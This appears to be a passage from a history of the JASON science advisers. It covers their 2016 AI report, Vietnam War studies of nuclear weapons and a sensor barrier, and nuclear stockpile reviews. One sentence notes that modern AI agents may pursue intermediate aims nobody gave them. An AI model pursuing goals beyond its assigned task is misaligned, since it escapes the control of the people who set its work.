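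The inference was reasonable for the systems of 2016, but it failed within a few years. In 2017 researchers introduced the transformer, a neural network design that the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) called a major breakthrough, and in 2018 OpenAI used it for GPT-1, its first large language model. JASON had described the training method for such models in a short passage on networks that handle sequences. The network is given a sentence one word at a time and trained to predict the next word. The Jasons suggested using it for translation and question answering, but they did not foresee that the same method, with far more text and far larger networks, would produce one model able to do many unrelated tasks.

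By October 2026 a single commercial system could write software, solve research problems in mathematics, discuss a photograph and work for hours on a computer with little supervision. The Jasons had thought that the machines of their day could not determine whether a man in a street photograph was about to tip a musician. They allowed that more data might change this, and it did. Experts still disagree about whether any current system deserves the name AGI. But AI no longer advances only within separate domains, and a small AGI budget would now leave out much of the most important research.

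In its fourth question to JASON, the Pentagon cited a 2015 open letter, signed by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, that cautioned about the dangers of AI. The Jasons replied that the supposed existential threats seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. They reasoned that the fears concerned machines with long-term goals of their own, that only AGI would have such goals, and that AGI was a small field without a breakthrough. In support, they quoted a panel of AI researchers convened by Stanford University, which had found no sign of an imminent threat and thought such machines unlikely in the near future.

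Their evidence for this was weaker than their evidence about reliability. They cited no survey of computer scientists, and they took part of their definition of AGI from Wikipedia. Russell briefed them on the prospects for general intelligence, but they did not set out or answer the case that he and others were making. He argued that a very capable system could do great harm while pursuing a badly specified goal that people had given it, even if it never developed a will of its own. The danger then depends largely on whether people can specify goals correctly and check the result, and JASON itself had said that the methods for this were immature.

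The press made JASON's conclusion sound firmer than it was. FAS wrote that sentient machines might stay "permanently in the realm of fiction", and Motherboard published *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*. JASON had made a claim about current research and the opinion of most computer scientists, and had not proved that AI would never be dangerous.

Expert opinion has since changed considerably. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with many leading academics, signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many researchers still reject that comparison, but "uninformed" no longer describes the people who make it. JASON's distinction between following rules and choosing goals is also harder to apply now. People still assign a modern AI agent its task, but the agent plans its own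 steps and may pursue intermediate aims that nobody gave it.

Hemley, JASON's chairman in 2019, praised the members' "very original perspectives" in WJCT's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On*. The AI report's chapter on reliability supports him, because the Jasons raised a problem there that many AI enthusiasts were ignoring. On existential risk, the Jasons mostly repeated the majority view of another discipline. Outsiders cannot tell how much AI expertise the team had, because the report does not name its authors.

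JASON also had no routine way to revise the report when the transformer appeared a few months later. Members may have returned to the subject in work the public has not seen, but an update would have required a new task order from an agency that wanted one.

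## Studies for the Vietnam War

In the 1960s the Jasons worked without task orders. DARPA gave them a block of money, and they chose each summer's topics themselves. Seymour Deitchman, an IDA analyst who worked with them, recalled in *An Insider's Account* that they had to clear the topics with the Pentagon, but he never knew it to refuse one. In the summer of 1966 they chose to study the Vietnam War. Four Jasons examined whether using nuclear weapons would help the United States there. A larger group designed a barrier of mines and electronic sensors to stop North Vietnam from supplying its forces in the South.

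### Origin and date of the nuclear study

Dyson told the Nautilus Institute in *What is JASON?* (2003) that the nuclear study grew out of a remark at a party, probably in the spring of 1966. A senior officer with access to President Johnson suggested that the Americans "toss in a nuke from time to time" to keep the enemy guessing. Dyson could not tell whether the officer was joking. Robert Gomer, a University of Chicago chemist, thought he had been the main instigator of the study. Weinberg remembered a rumor that somebody in the Pentagon or the White House was pushing the idea.

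Deitchman had heard the same loose talk from some military planners, who told him that "a few nukes" would close the Mu Gia Pass, through which much of North Vietnam's traffic entered Laos. At first he suspected that Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had raised the question, but later accepted that the four scientists had probably put it on the list themselves and that McNamara had agreed to it.

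Some accounts date "Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia" to 1966 and others to 1967. The Jasons did the work at their 1966 summer session in Santa Barbara, California, and IDA published the study in March 1967. Weinberg remembered doing the work in the summer of 1967 until he noticed the date on the cover. The study cites a magazine issue of 19 August 1966, so the Jasons were still writing at about the time the session ended.

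### Targets and weapons

In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (1967), Dyson, Gomer, Weinberg and the physicist Courtenay Wright set out to test the view, which most military experts held on intuition, that nuclear weapons would bring no military advantage great enough to justify the political harm. The study took three person-months. To stay clear of political and moral judgments, they considered only tactical use, meaning strikes on military targets within the war zone that avoided civilians as far as practicable.

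They went through the possible targets one type at a time.

| Target | What nuclear weapons could do | What limited the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | Kill or wound about 100 per strike, in war games with massed armies | The enemy moved in small groups under trees |
| Base areas in South Vietnam | Destroy even deep tunnels | Patrols first had to find the tunnels, and fallout could reach Saigon or Cambodia |
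| Bridges | Destroy them more surely than ordinary bombs | A new guided missile with a conventional warhead might do almost as well |
| Airfields | Close the ten that North Vietnam still had in use | The authors named no serious limit |
| Forest trails | Block them with fallen trees | Workers could reopen most of them in a month or two |

Finding troops was harder than killing them. In one Army exercise, a fast observation plane made eight flights over troops, tanks and trucks and found none of them. A slower plane found 31 percent of its targets.

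"Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia", a 1967 JASON study, considered using nuclear weapons to block trails with fallen trees. It assumed that each worker could clear ten feet of trail a day, a guess chosen because one foot seemed too little and 100 feet too much. At that rate, 50,000 workers could clear nearly 100 miles a day. Because "a tree can only be blown down once", the United States could not repeat the effect in the same place.

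They also calculated whether fallout could close a frontier. Suppose that bombs spread Y megatons of fission products evenly along a front L miles wide, and that T days later a man walks across at V miles per hour. His radiation dose, in units called rem, is roughly

dose = 60,000 × Y / (L × V × T^1.2)

The depth of the contaminated strip does not affect the dose, because a deeper strip spreads the fallout more thinly but takes longer to cross. A man who walks across at three miles per hour two weeks after the explosions receives 800 × Y / L rem, where Y is the total yield in megatons and L is the length of the front in miles. The study assumed that soldiers would accept 40 rem, which would not make them noticeably ill. To reach even that dose, the United States would need one megaton for every 20 miles of front every two weeks, or 130 megatons a year for a 100-mile front.

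People living 200 miles downwind would receive about 400 rem over the same year, ten times the dose of a soldier who crossed once. The study called this lethal but probably overstated the danger, because 400 rem kills about half of those who receive it all at once and does less harm when spread over a year. Even so, the barrier would have injured distant villagers more than the soldiers it was meant to stop.

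"Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia" is best known for its estimate that matching the conventional bombing of North Vietnam would take about 3,000 nuclear weapons a year. American aircraft had flown more than 28,000 attack sorties against the North in the year to February 1966. An earlier study by RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, had equated one nuclear weapon with about 12 conventional sorties, which implies about 2,400 weapons. The JASON study raised the figure because the bombing had paused for 37 days that year. It concluded that even this campaign would leave the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South, able to carry supplies by bicycle and on their backs.

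In one of RAND's war games, the American side killed 140,000 invaders with 208 nuclear weapons in 30 days. But RAND's players had sent 310,000 men through mountain passes within a few days, whereas the North Vietnamese army moved in small groups over months. In games run by the Army's contractor, the Research Analysis Corporation, the enemy reacted intelligently, and nuclear weapons did much less damage. The four Jasons concluded that RAND's estimates were probably ten times too high. They thought the war would have returned to stalemate if either set of games had continued for years.

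The JASON study of tactical nuclear weapons dealt mainly with bombs dropped from aircraft. The Nautilus Institute's *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in 1966* notes that the study seems to have left out nuclear artillery shells and short-range missiles. Including them probably would not have changed the result, since gunners also need to know where the enemy is.

### Retaliation against American bases

The second half of the study concerned what would happen if the Soviet Union or China gave nuclear weapons to North Vietnam or the Viet Cong. American forces were far easier to hit than their opponents because they were concentrated in 14 main bases. These contained about 70 target areas, each roughly two miles across and full of troops, aircraft or stores. About 100 weapons of ten kilotons, somewhat smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, could essentially destroy the American ability to fight in Vietnam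 if guerrillas fired them all at about the same time. The study estimated that guerrillas would need 150 to allow for weapons that failed or were captured. Three such explosions on troop barracks would kill about 5,000 Americans, as many as were then dying in the war each year.

"Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia" said that guerrillas could carry small nuclear weapons in pieces down the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of routes through Laos, and fire them from mortars. It estimated that a light attack would be possible within weeks and a heavy one within three to six months. The United States could protect its troops with blast shelters, at $250 million for sleeping space alone, but building them would show the enemy that it expected a nuclear war.

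This half depends on a guess about how the Soviet Union would respond. China had too few weapons to sustain a campaign, so the danger came mostly from the Soviet Union. The study gave good reasons why Soviet leaders might feel bound to respond, such as their rivalry with China, but acknowledged that fear of a general war might deter them. If the Soviet Union had stayed out, only the weaker conclusion would stand, that nuclear weapons would not decide the war. Kucia's *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam* presented the common opinion about political cost as the study's conclusion, although the study had quoted it as a view to test.

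The JASON scientists intended to keep politics out of "Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia", but they included a short section on it. They judged that the political effects of using the weapons in Vietnam would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic". They worried that guerrillas elsewhere would copy the example and attack the Panama Canal or Tel Aviv with nuclear weapons.

### What the authors left out

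After the Pentagon released the report, Weinberg told the Nautilus Institute that the analysis was honest but that the conclusions were "pretty much what we expected from the beginning". He said he would not have helped write it if he had expected different conclusions, for ethical reasons that the report omitted. He and his co-authors feared that moral arguments would make the analysis look biased, and thought that readers could make ethical judgments for themselves. Gomer also said that they wanted to show that using nuclear weapons would be immoral folly, but knew that this argument would "cut little ice" with the people in power.

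The study is therefore best read as the work of people who had already taken a side. That does not make the calculations wrong. The four authors conceded that airfields and bridges were good targets, and they stated their assumptions so that critics could change them. But officials had no way of knowing that the four had chosen a question whose answer they expected to like. They would probably have written nothing if nuclear weapons had looked useful, and officials would not have known why.

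### Did the study end talk of nuclear use?

Deitchman returned to the Pentagon in the autumn of 1966 and heard no more talk of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. He inferred that McNamara had read the study and refused to consider the idea. Gordon MacDonald, a geophysicist and Jason, was an IDA vice president at the time. He said in an interview in the 1990s that the study's grim picture had a major effect on Johnson and McNamara and was central to the disagreement with the military chiefs that led to McNamara's resignation.

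Both men spoke from memory decades later, and other people's memories conflict with theirs. Deitchman could not recall any discussion of nuclear weapons when the Jasons met McNamara around the start of September 1966. McNamara had marked pages of their work and asked mainly about the sensor barrier. Harold Lewis, JASON's chairman that summer, told the interviewer that the nuclear study was "no big deal". Harold Brown, who had been the Pentagon's research director, did not remember being briefed on it, although he may already have left that post. Weinberg never learned whether the study had any effect.

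Some talk of using nuclear weapons also continued. In February 1968, while North Vietnamese troops besieged the Marines at Khe Sanh, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked for a study of nuclear options in case the base was about to fall. When the interviewer raised this, Deitchman said he was speaking only of what he himself had been hearing.

JASON's nuclear study may have strengthened McNamara's resistance, but there is little evidence that it changed his mind. The scientists who wrote it said that most experts already opposed nuclear use. Levi adds in *JASON's Tactical Lessons* that nobody knows how seriously the government considered it. MacDonald may also have confused the nuclear study with JASON's report on the bombing of North Vietnam, which the Pentagon recorded at the time as having influenced McNamara.

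### The sensor barrier

Newspapers published the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, in 1971. *Science Against the People* (Brown, Brown and colleagues, 1972), a pamphlet by anti-war scientists at Berkeley, quoted the history at length. Early in 1966, several scientists from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology persuaded Defense Secretary Robert McNamara to sponsor a study of the war, and he asked them to consider a fence across the infiltration routes. They joined forces with JASON, and 47 scientists took part.

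The scientists' first finding was that the bombing had no measurable direct effect on North Vietnam's ability to fight in the South. The country was mostly agricultural and imported its weapons, so bombers had little to destroy. According to Deitchman, John McNaughton, one of McNamara's assistant secretaries, complained that the scientists had failed to prove that he had a winning strategy, rather than concluding that he needed another one.

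As an alternative to the bombing, they proposed a barrier in two parts:

- To stop people on foot, aircraft would scatter small mines over a strip about 100 kilometers long and five kilometers deep. Microphones would pick up the explosions, and aircraft would drop cluster bombs on the place.
- To stop trucks, aircraft would drop a microphone every mile or so along the roads of Laos. Patrol planes would listen day and night and direct bombers to any convoy they heard.

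The barrier would cost about $800 million a year and use 20 million mines a month, enough for one per 25 square meters of the main minefield. The scientists expected the North Vietnamese to sweep the mines, fool the sensors and find other routes, and they planned for a continuing "battle of the barrier". Deitchman recalled telling McNamara that the chance of success was about one in twenty. McNamara went ahead anyway, and in September 1966 put a general in charge of the project.

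By late 1967 the part of the barrier aimed at trucks was operating in Laos as Igloo White. Jets dropped sound and vibration sensors, some disguised as plants, and an aircraft relayed their signals to a computer center in Thailand. Staff there planned the air strikes, and the pilots usually did not see their targets. The minefield meant to stop people on foot did not take the form the scientists had proposed. Deitchman wrote that the military used the minefield's sensors around Khe Sanh, where they helped artillery crews find the besiegers, and that ground troops elsewhere adopted similar devices.

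Most of the praise for the system came from people responsible for it. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told the Senate in 1969 that the enemy had never got through a field of hand-laid sensors. Deitchman, who had helped to design the barrier, considered the sensors very important in ending the siege of Khe Sanh, but he also credited heavy conventional bombardment. The enemy found cheap countermeasures, such as an open pail of urine that could deceive a helicopter's "people-sniffer". North Vietnam attacked inside South Vietnam with tanks and heavy equipment in the spring of 1972, so the barrier had not cut off the supply of men and weapons. It also failed to replace the bombing, which continued alongside it until 1968 and resumed in 1972.

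### Dyson's claim about JASON East

In an interview with Web of Stories, Dyson said that the barrier was not really a JASON project. He attributed it to JASON East, a separate and more senior group in Massachusetts that had borrowed JASON's name and administration.

He was partly right, but JASON shared responsibility for the barrier's design. The Massachusetts scientists proposed the study, many of the 47 participants were not Jasons, and an anti-war blog, bfeldman68 (2018), mentions a "Jason East Project No. 2" in September 1966. But Goldberger, who was JASON's chairman until that year, told the Berkeley scientists that "the true Jason group" had worked on the barrier in Santa Barbara, and he objected only to giving JASON credit for the whole effort. Deitchman remembered drafting the basic scheme in an afternoon with five Jasons, including the physicists Henry Kendall and George Zweig.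 The two men's accounts agree, and both worked directly on the summer study, whereas Dyson spent that session on nuclear weapons.

### Exposure and protest

The public learned of JASON's war work through leaks. In 1970 an anti-war student group published the minutes of a 1967 JASON seminar on counterinsurgency, in which Gell-Mann asked how villagers would react to "increasing police density or ear cutting". The Pentagon Papers followed a year later. The nuclear study's title and its four authors' names had also become known soon after IDA distributed it, but the text stayed secret, so Weinberg could not correct people who assumed that the four had recommended using nuclear weapons. The Pentagon released a censored copy in December 2002, after a 19-year wait according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*.

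Sponsor ownership thus harmed the advisers as well as the public. Officials could have cleared the authors' names by releasing a few pages.

Protesters made life difficult for JASON members. In June 1972 young French scientists drove Gell-Mann out of the Collège de France in Paris, where he had come to lecture on particle physics, after he said he was "not free to answer" their questions about JASON. That September, 300 people at a physics meeting in Trieste denounced five Jasons as war criminals. Wigner told them he was flattered. In the United States somebody burned down MacDonald's garage, and Garwin was called a baby killer. Most American physicists kept out of the dispute. At one conference only 21 of more than 700 participants signed a statement condemning scientists who worked on the war, and most of the 21 were European.

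Some Jasons withdrew. Goldberger last took part full-time in 1967 and then became an adviser. Donald Glaser, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the bombing report, stopped taking part after 1966 but remained a member to keep his security clearance. "They used us technically but didn't listen to us," he said. Another member told the American Institute of Physics that he had resigned because he was disillusioned over Vietnam. JASON survived, moved from IDA to SRI and took on more civilian work.

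### The dispute over complicity

Brown and colleagues argued that the Jasons had helped to prolong the war. Sensors and remote bombing reduced American casualties, which made the war easier for American voters to tolerate, while Vietnamese and Laotians continued to die. The sensors could not distinguish soldiers from farmers. Officials could also use the advisers' prestige by citing their approval, while secrecy kept critics from examining the advice. On this view, a scientist who answers only the technical question still supports the policy, because the sponsor has already decided how to use the answer.

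According to the pamphlet, Watson and Townes defended technical advice as non-political, but both men said the pamphlet misrepresented them. Goldberger, who accepted its summary of his views, defended advising on other grounds. By 1966 he thought the American role in Vietnam was completely immoral. He hoped the barrier would replace the bombing, spare civilians and let the fighting shrink until newspapers reported it "only on page 34". He also argued that scientists with inside knowledge were the most credible opponents of wasteful weapons, and pointed to the Jasons who had publicly opposed the Safeguard missile-defense system.

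Goldberger's account explains why he joined the study, but not what some Jasons did later. In 1970 the Pentagon office that ran the barrier was about to close. Its director told Congress that members of its scientific committee, including Garwin and Lewis, had persuaded Foster to keep it open. The office then began to develop sensors for use around the world, so its work could no longer be defended only as a way out of Vietnam.

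Both sides also tended to exaggerate JASON's importance. The barrier's designers wrote that the concept differed little from earlier suggestions, and many of the mines and sensors already existed. The scientists added a detailed plan and enough authority to help McNamara overrule skeptical generals. This supports the charge that they lent the project legitimacy more than the charge that they invented automated war. If JASON's advice was "a one percent effect", as Goldberger called it, its defenders can rarely claim that insiders prevented something worse.

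"Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia" is the best example for JASON's defenders because it used careful figures to support a conclusion that almost everyone now accepts, though it did not settle the matter. The JASON members who wrote it were able to do this because they chose their own question. Those who designed the barrier were answering McNamara's question, and had no say over whether he would use their answer to replace the bombing or add to it.

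## Studies of nuclear testing and replacement warheads

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. Since then, JASON's main nuclear role has been to check the weapons laboratories' claims about the condition of the stockpile, first for the Department of Energy and later for its NNSA.

### Why the laboratories needed an outside reviewer

Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear parts of American warheads, and Sandia designs most of the rest. The same three laboratories tell the government whether the weapons work. Anastasio, then the director of Los Alamos, told the Senate that the laboratories both assess the stockpile and carry out the programs that extend its life. A director who reports a serious problem is therefore often describing work that the government will pay his laboratory to do.

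Officials in Washington can rarely check such a report themselves, because the evidence is secret and most people who understand warhead design work at a laboratory or used to. The watchdog group POGO (2012) claimed that lobbying by laboratory directors had pushed the laboratories' funding above Cold War levels. Lobbying gives the department and Congress a reason to want a second opinion from cleared scientists whom the laboratories do not pay, though it does not make a director's technical judgment wrong.

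The department also wanted support for its own plans. After testing stopped, Congress told it to preserve the country's skills in nuclear weapons. It set up the stockpile stewardship program, which relies on computer simulation, laboratory experiments and the inspection of old warheads instead of nuclear tests. In 1994 the department asked JASON to review the program. Greg Mello, a disarmament campaigner in New Mexico, thought the questions almost guaranteed a favorable answer. In *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, Mello (1995) pointed out that the department asked how the program would contribute to science, skills and confidence in the weapons, but not which of the expensive new machines were necessary or whether inspecting and rebuilding warheads would maintain the stockpile more cheaply. The Jasons endorsed most of the machines.

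Mello also questioned the independence of Sidney Drell, the physicist who chaired that study. Drell worked at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, which received about $180 million a year from the department. Mello did not accuse him of dishonesty, and the money paid for particle physics rather than weapons. But Drell's conflict of interest was larger than that of most Jasons, and he chaired the more important study of nuclear testing the following year.

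### Certification, margins and uncertainties

A modern American warhead has two stages. The first, called the primary, contains a hollow plutonium pit surrounded by high explosive. The explosive crushes the pit until a fission chain reaction begins. The heat then fuses a small amount of deuterium and tritium gas, two heavy forms of hydrogen, inside the pit. This fusion releases little energy, but its neutrons split much more of the plutonium. Laboratories find this process, called boosting, hard to simulate. Radiation from the primary then compresses the second stage, or secondary, which produces most of the weapon's energy.

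If the primary's yield is too low to set off the secondary, a weapon designed for hundreds of kilotons may produce only a few. The laboratories therefore study the performance margin, the difference between the lowest yield they expect from the primary and the lowest yield that will set off the secondary.

Certification is a formal judgment that a type of warhead meets the military's requirements. To support that judgment, the laboratories compare the margin, M, with the uncertainty, U, which comes from imperfect measurements, imperfect computer models and small differences in manufacture. They want the ratio M/U to be comfortably above 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that a primary is expected to yield 8 kilotons and the secondary needs 6, so M is 2 kilotons. If U is 1 kiloton, the ratio is 2 and the margin more than covers the uncertainty. If U is 2.5 kilotons, the ratio is 0.8 and the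 weapon might not work.

Aging can reduce a weapon's margin (M), and JASON (2026) defined the lifetime of a pit as the time until its aging plutonium reduces that margin too much. Rebuilding a part by a new method can increase the uncertainty (U), because the rebuilt weapon differs from the one tested. But engineers can improve the ratio of M to U without a nuclear test. Half of a weapon's tritium decays in about 12 years, so replacing the gas more often increases M, and better science reduces U. Most of JASON's advice on the stockpile follows from comparing M with U.

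### The 1995 study of nuclear testing

In 1995 governments were negotiating a treaty to ban nuclear tests, but they disagreed about what counted as a test. The United States wanted to allow explosions of up to four pounds of TNT equivalent, while France and Russia wanted to allow some of between 10 and 200 tons. William Perry, the US secretary of defense, said he was considering several options. According to The Independent, they included no tests, explosions of a few pounds, and a controversial new proposal for tests of "several hundred tons".

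The Department of Energy asked JASON how useful each kind of test would be. *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995) reviewed the history, margins and signs of aging of every weapon type that the United States planned to keep. The panel's 14 members included familiar Jasons such as Dyson and Garwin, but also John Richter and John Kammerdiener, who had designed weapons at Los Alamos; Seymour Sack, who had designed primaries at Livermore; and Robert Peurifoy, a former vice president of Sandia.

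JASON's 1995 study *Nuclear Testing* expressed high confidence in the safety, reliability and performance margins of the US nuclear stockpile, based on 50 years of experience and more than 1,000 tests, about 150 of them on modern weapon types in the previous 20 years. It then considered what further tests at different yields could add.

| Yield of the test | What it could show | The panel's judgment |
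|---|---|---|
| None, because the material never sustains a chain reaction | How weapons materials behave under realistic conditions | Useful, and a test ban should allow it |
| Up to 4 pounds | At best, that an accidental detonation of the explosive at one point would not cause a nuclear explosion | No present or expected need |
| Up to 100 tons | Part of the fission that comes before boosting | Incomplete and possibly misleading |
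| About 500 tons | Whether the boost gas ignites and starts to burn | Useful for the stockpile only if testing never stopped |
| More than 10,000 tons | Whether the primary reaches full yield and ignites the secondary | Possibly necessary if a serious fault appeared |

Hydronuclear tests, which have yields equivalent to up to four pounds of TNT, reveal little about small changes in a real weapon's margin. To keep the yield so low, designers must change the primary so drastically that it no longer implodes like the real one.

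The case for 500-ton tests was stronger, and the panel took it seriously. At that yield the boost gas begins to burn, and designers can extrapolate from the result to the full yield of an identical primary. If aging forced the laboratories to rebuild a primary in 2015, they could test the rebuilt version to gain confidence in it, but only if testing were still legal. A few years of 500-ton tests in the 1990s would have improved the computer models but provided no direct evidence about weapons the laboratories had not yet rebuilt. Permanently allowing such tests would have turned the ban into a treaty that only limited their size.

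The panel also reviewed the faults that had required nuclear tests in the past. Most came from incomplete design work, partly because earlier designers knew less and had weaker computers, and the panel was persuaded that the laboratories had corrected them. If a new fault were serious enough to need a test, a useful one would probably have to exceed ten kilotons, so permission for small tests would not help. The United States would have to withdraw under the treaty's standard "supreme national interest" clause. Given that clause, the panel found its conclusions consistent with a permanent test ban.

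The panel assumed that the United States would design no new nuclear weapons. Its advice also depended on steady funding for stewardship and a working industry to rebuild aging parts. The panel warned engineers against "improvements" that might make a reliable weapon less reliable, and it acknowledged that accumulated changes might eventually reduce confidence. It had not studied in detail how to catch a country that cheated with very small tests, and noted only that inspectors would have to work on site with the host country's cooperation.

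### From the report to the test ban

Officials cleared the summary for release on 4 August 1995. A week later President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a "true zero yield" ban, with no exemption for small explosions. He also ordered a yearly certification of the stockpile and said he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if his secretaries of defense and energy could no longer certify a critical weapon type.

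Clinton's decision ruled out both of the options for explosive tests that Perry had described. JASON had seen no persuasive case for tests of a few pounds. It had accepted that continuing tests of about 500 tons could add to confidence, but gave them a lower priority than stewardship and larger margins, and did not decide whether they were worth their cost and political impact. The study probably made it easier for the Pentagon to give up both options, but its effect on Perry's own view is harder to establish. Clinton had wanted a treaty since 1993, and in his announcement he relied on assurances from the energy secretary and the laboratory directors. Drell, who worked on the study, said in a 2004 interview that it "really made the case" that a ban was consistent with national security, but he did not claim that it had decided the matter (Palevsky, *Interview with Sidney Drell*, 2007).

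Supporters of testing attacked the study. Spring (1995), in *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, accused Drell of reversing himself. According to Spring, a panel Drell led for the House Armed Services Committee in 1990 had found nuclear tests necessary, and Drell had defended that view as late as 1992. Spring could not explain the change, but one explanation is that the 1990 panel was looking for ways to make the weapons safer, and a new safety feature inside a primary might well need a test. The 1995 panel asked whether existing designs would keep working. Spring was right, though, that the study was less absolute than the president's policy, since the panel had conceded that continuing tests below a kiloton could add to long-term confidence.

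On 4 August 1995, the Senate voted 56 to 44 to keep money for hydronuclear experiments, and both sides in the debate cited the Jasons. In a speech on 5 September (Congressional Record 1995), a senator defended tests that his opponents wanted to stop by quoting the panel's support for experiments that "do not reach criticality". But hydronuclear tests do reach criticality, and the panel had found no persuasive case for them. Drell complained that people were misrepresenting the study.

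The same senator called it a political report with "generally preordained" conclusions, on a subject outside JASON's expertise. The charge about expertise was weak, because three of the panel's members had designed nuclear weapons. The charge of preordained conclusions had more basis, because Garwin had signed a letter in 1978 arguing that the laboratories could maintain the stockpile under a permanent test ban. The senator's most serious argument was that confidence in the stockpile would inevitably decline without tests, and that Congress needed to decide how much decline it could accept. By 2004, Drell believed that confidence had instead grown considerably, thanks to the laboratories' work under the stewardship program.

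The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the United States has continued to observe the moratorium on explosive tests. In 2025 President Trump said the country would resume testing "immediately", although some commentators quoted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings December 2025* (2025) thought he had confused warhead tests with missile tests. The 1995 argument against small tests still applies to the older weapon types, but it applies less clearly to the W93, a new Navy warhead that the NNSA has since begun to develop, because the panel assumed there would be no new designs.

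### Replacement warheads and the 2009 study

In the 2000s the debate shifted from nuclear testing to replacing warheads. The NNSA's life extension programs replaced old parts with nearly identical new ones, without changing the pits. Officials at the NNSA and the laboratories feared that many small changes would add up and make the warheads different from the designs they had tested. They proposed the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design that would be easier to manufacture and have larger margins. Larger margins are an advantage, but designers had never tested the new warhead, so the uncertainty was harder to estimate.

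JASON reviewed the Reliable Replacement Warhead (RRW) design in 2007. According to Arms Control Wonk's *JASON Questions RRW* (2007), the panel found that the plan for certifying the design needed further development, including new experiments and better computer models. Congress cut off funding for the warhead that December. In February 2008 the House Armed Services Committee asked for a JASON study of the life extension programs for existing warheads, and the NNSA wrote the detailed questions. Schwitters, who had already criticized the government's treatment of JASON, chaired this second study.

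The public summary, JASON's *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP)* (2009), compared three approaches that the NNSA had defined:

- Refurbishment replaces parts with nearly identical ones before they degrade.
- Reuse takes surplus pits and secondaries from other types of warhead.
- Replacement substitutes modern designs for some or all of the parts.

The panel found "no evidence" that accumulated changes had increased the risk to certification of the deployed warheads. It concluded that continuing the existing kind of refurbishment could extend their lives for decades with no expected loss of confidence. These findings contradicted the main argument for a replacement warhead.

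The government had kept some warheads certified by relaxing the military requirements they had to meet. A reader who saw only the headline finding would not know this, but the panel did disclose it. The panel explained that the weapons had not deteriorated. Scientists had come to understand their original performance better and found that it did not fully meet the original requirements. The panel added that refurbishment could meet all but one of the original major requirements if the military wanted to restore them.

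The Jasons wrote that the difficulty of certifying a warhead depended on its margins and uncertainties, whichever approach engineers used, and recommended studying the benefits of reuse and replacement in case requirements changed. They also examined "surety", the NNSA's term for safety, security and protection against unauthorized use. They found that reusing existing parts would allow engineers to add every proposed surety feature to the bombs and cruise missiles carried by aircraft. For ballistic-missile warheads, the features inside the nuclear package would require reuse or replacement. The panel did not say whether the country needed these features.

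The report's strongest warnings were about inspections and expertise. It said the surveillance program, in which the laboratories examine warheads from the stockpile for signs of trouble, was "becoming inadequate". It also said that unstable funding, worsening conditions and a sense that the work no longer mattered threatened the expertise on which every approach depended.

### Officials and campaigners respond

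The House subcommittee released the summary on 19 November 2009. The NNSA endorsed the recommendations but said that some findings gave "a different perspective" without the context of the full classified report. Collina's *Scientists See Stockpile Lasting for Decades* cites congressional staff who said the NNSA meant problems that better surveillance might yet reveal. If so, the classified report covered the unknowns at greater length but contained no hidden evidence against the summary.

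Opponents of a replacement warhead were delighted by the study. "Warhead replacement is dead. Or it should be," wrote Lewis (2009) in *JASON LEP Study*. At the Federation of American Scientists, Kristensen and Oelrich called the study an unambiguous rejection of the NNSA's case and predicted that supporters of new warheads would fall back on surety and the need to train designers. The Arms Control Association used the study to argue for ratifying the test ban treaty. Stephen Young of the Union of Concerned Scientists went further, telling Physics Today (*JASON advisers say nuclear arsenal is good to go for decades*, 2009) that the country could maintain its weapons indefinitely "by simply continuing to do what we are already doing". JASON had written of decades, not an indefinite period, and had warned that existing efforts were not enough because the surveillance program was failing.

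Representative Michael Turner, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, joined its Democratic chairman in praising the recommendations. He then asked the three laboratory directors for their opinions and released their letters in March 2010, shortly before the Obama administration published its nuclear strategy. Lugo's *Lab Chiefs Question JASON Study Summary* reported that George Miller of Livermore thought the summary understated the risks of keeping the force reliable. Michael Anastasio of Los Alamos generally agreed with the study but thought people had misinterpreted parts of it. He argued that nobody could know in advance whether greater scientific understanding would increase confidence or reveal new problems. His caution is reasonable, but it applies as much to replacement warheads as to old ones.

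The most specific criticism came from Sandia. Hunter (2010), in *Response to Request Regarding JASON Report on Life Extension Options*, noted that the panel wrote as if its findings covered entire warheads, though it had mainly studied the nuclear package. The criticism was fair because the panel's own definition of a warhead included the non-nuclear components. Hunter wrote that these parts age and that confidence in them suffers. He wanted modern replacements, which Sandia would design. But engineers can test these parts fully without a nuclear explosion, and few people in the dispute objected to replacing them. He also thought relaxing military requirements was a poor way to sustain the force, and this was the weakest point in the panel's account of certification.

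According to the Arms Control Association's *National Lab Directors Respond to JASON Report*, none of the letters contradicted the main finding. That summary was a little generous, since one letter that Turner quoted included a warning that the available remedies were "reaching their limits". The Los Alamos Study Group's *Labs Strike Back at Efforts to Halt Nuclear Warhead Innovation* (2010), a press release from Mello's organization, accused the directors of lobbying for designs and budgets that would benefit them. Its best evidence was Anastasio's letter, which went beyond technical assessment to recommend new safety and security features for the whole stockpile. All three directors, however, agreed with JASON about surveillance and unstable funding, so the laboratories' financial interest did not make all their claims wrong.

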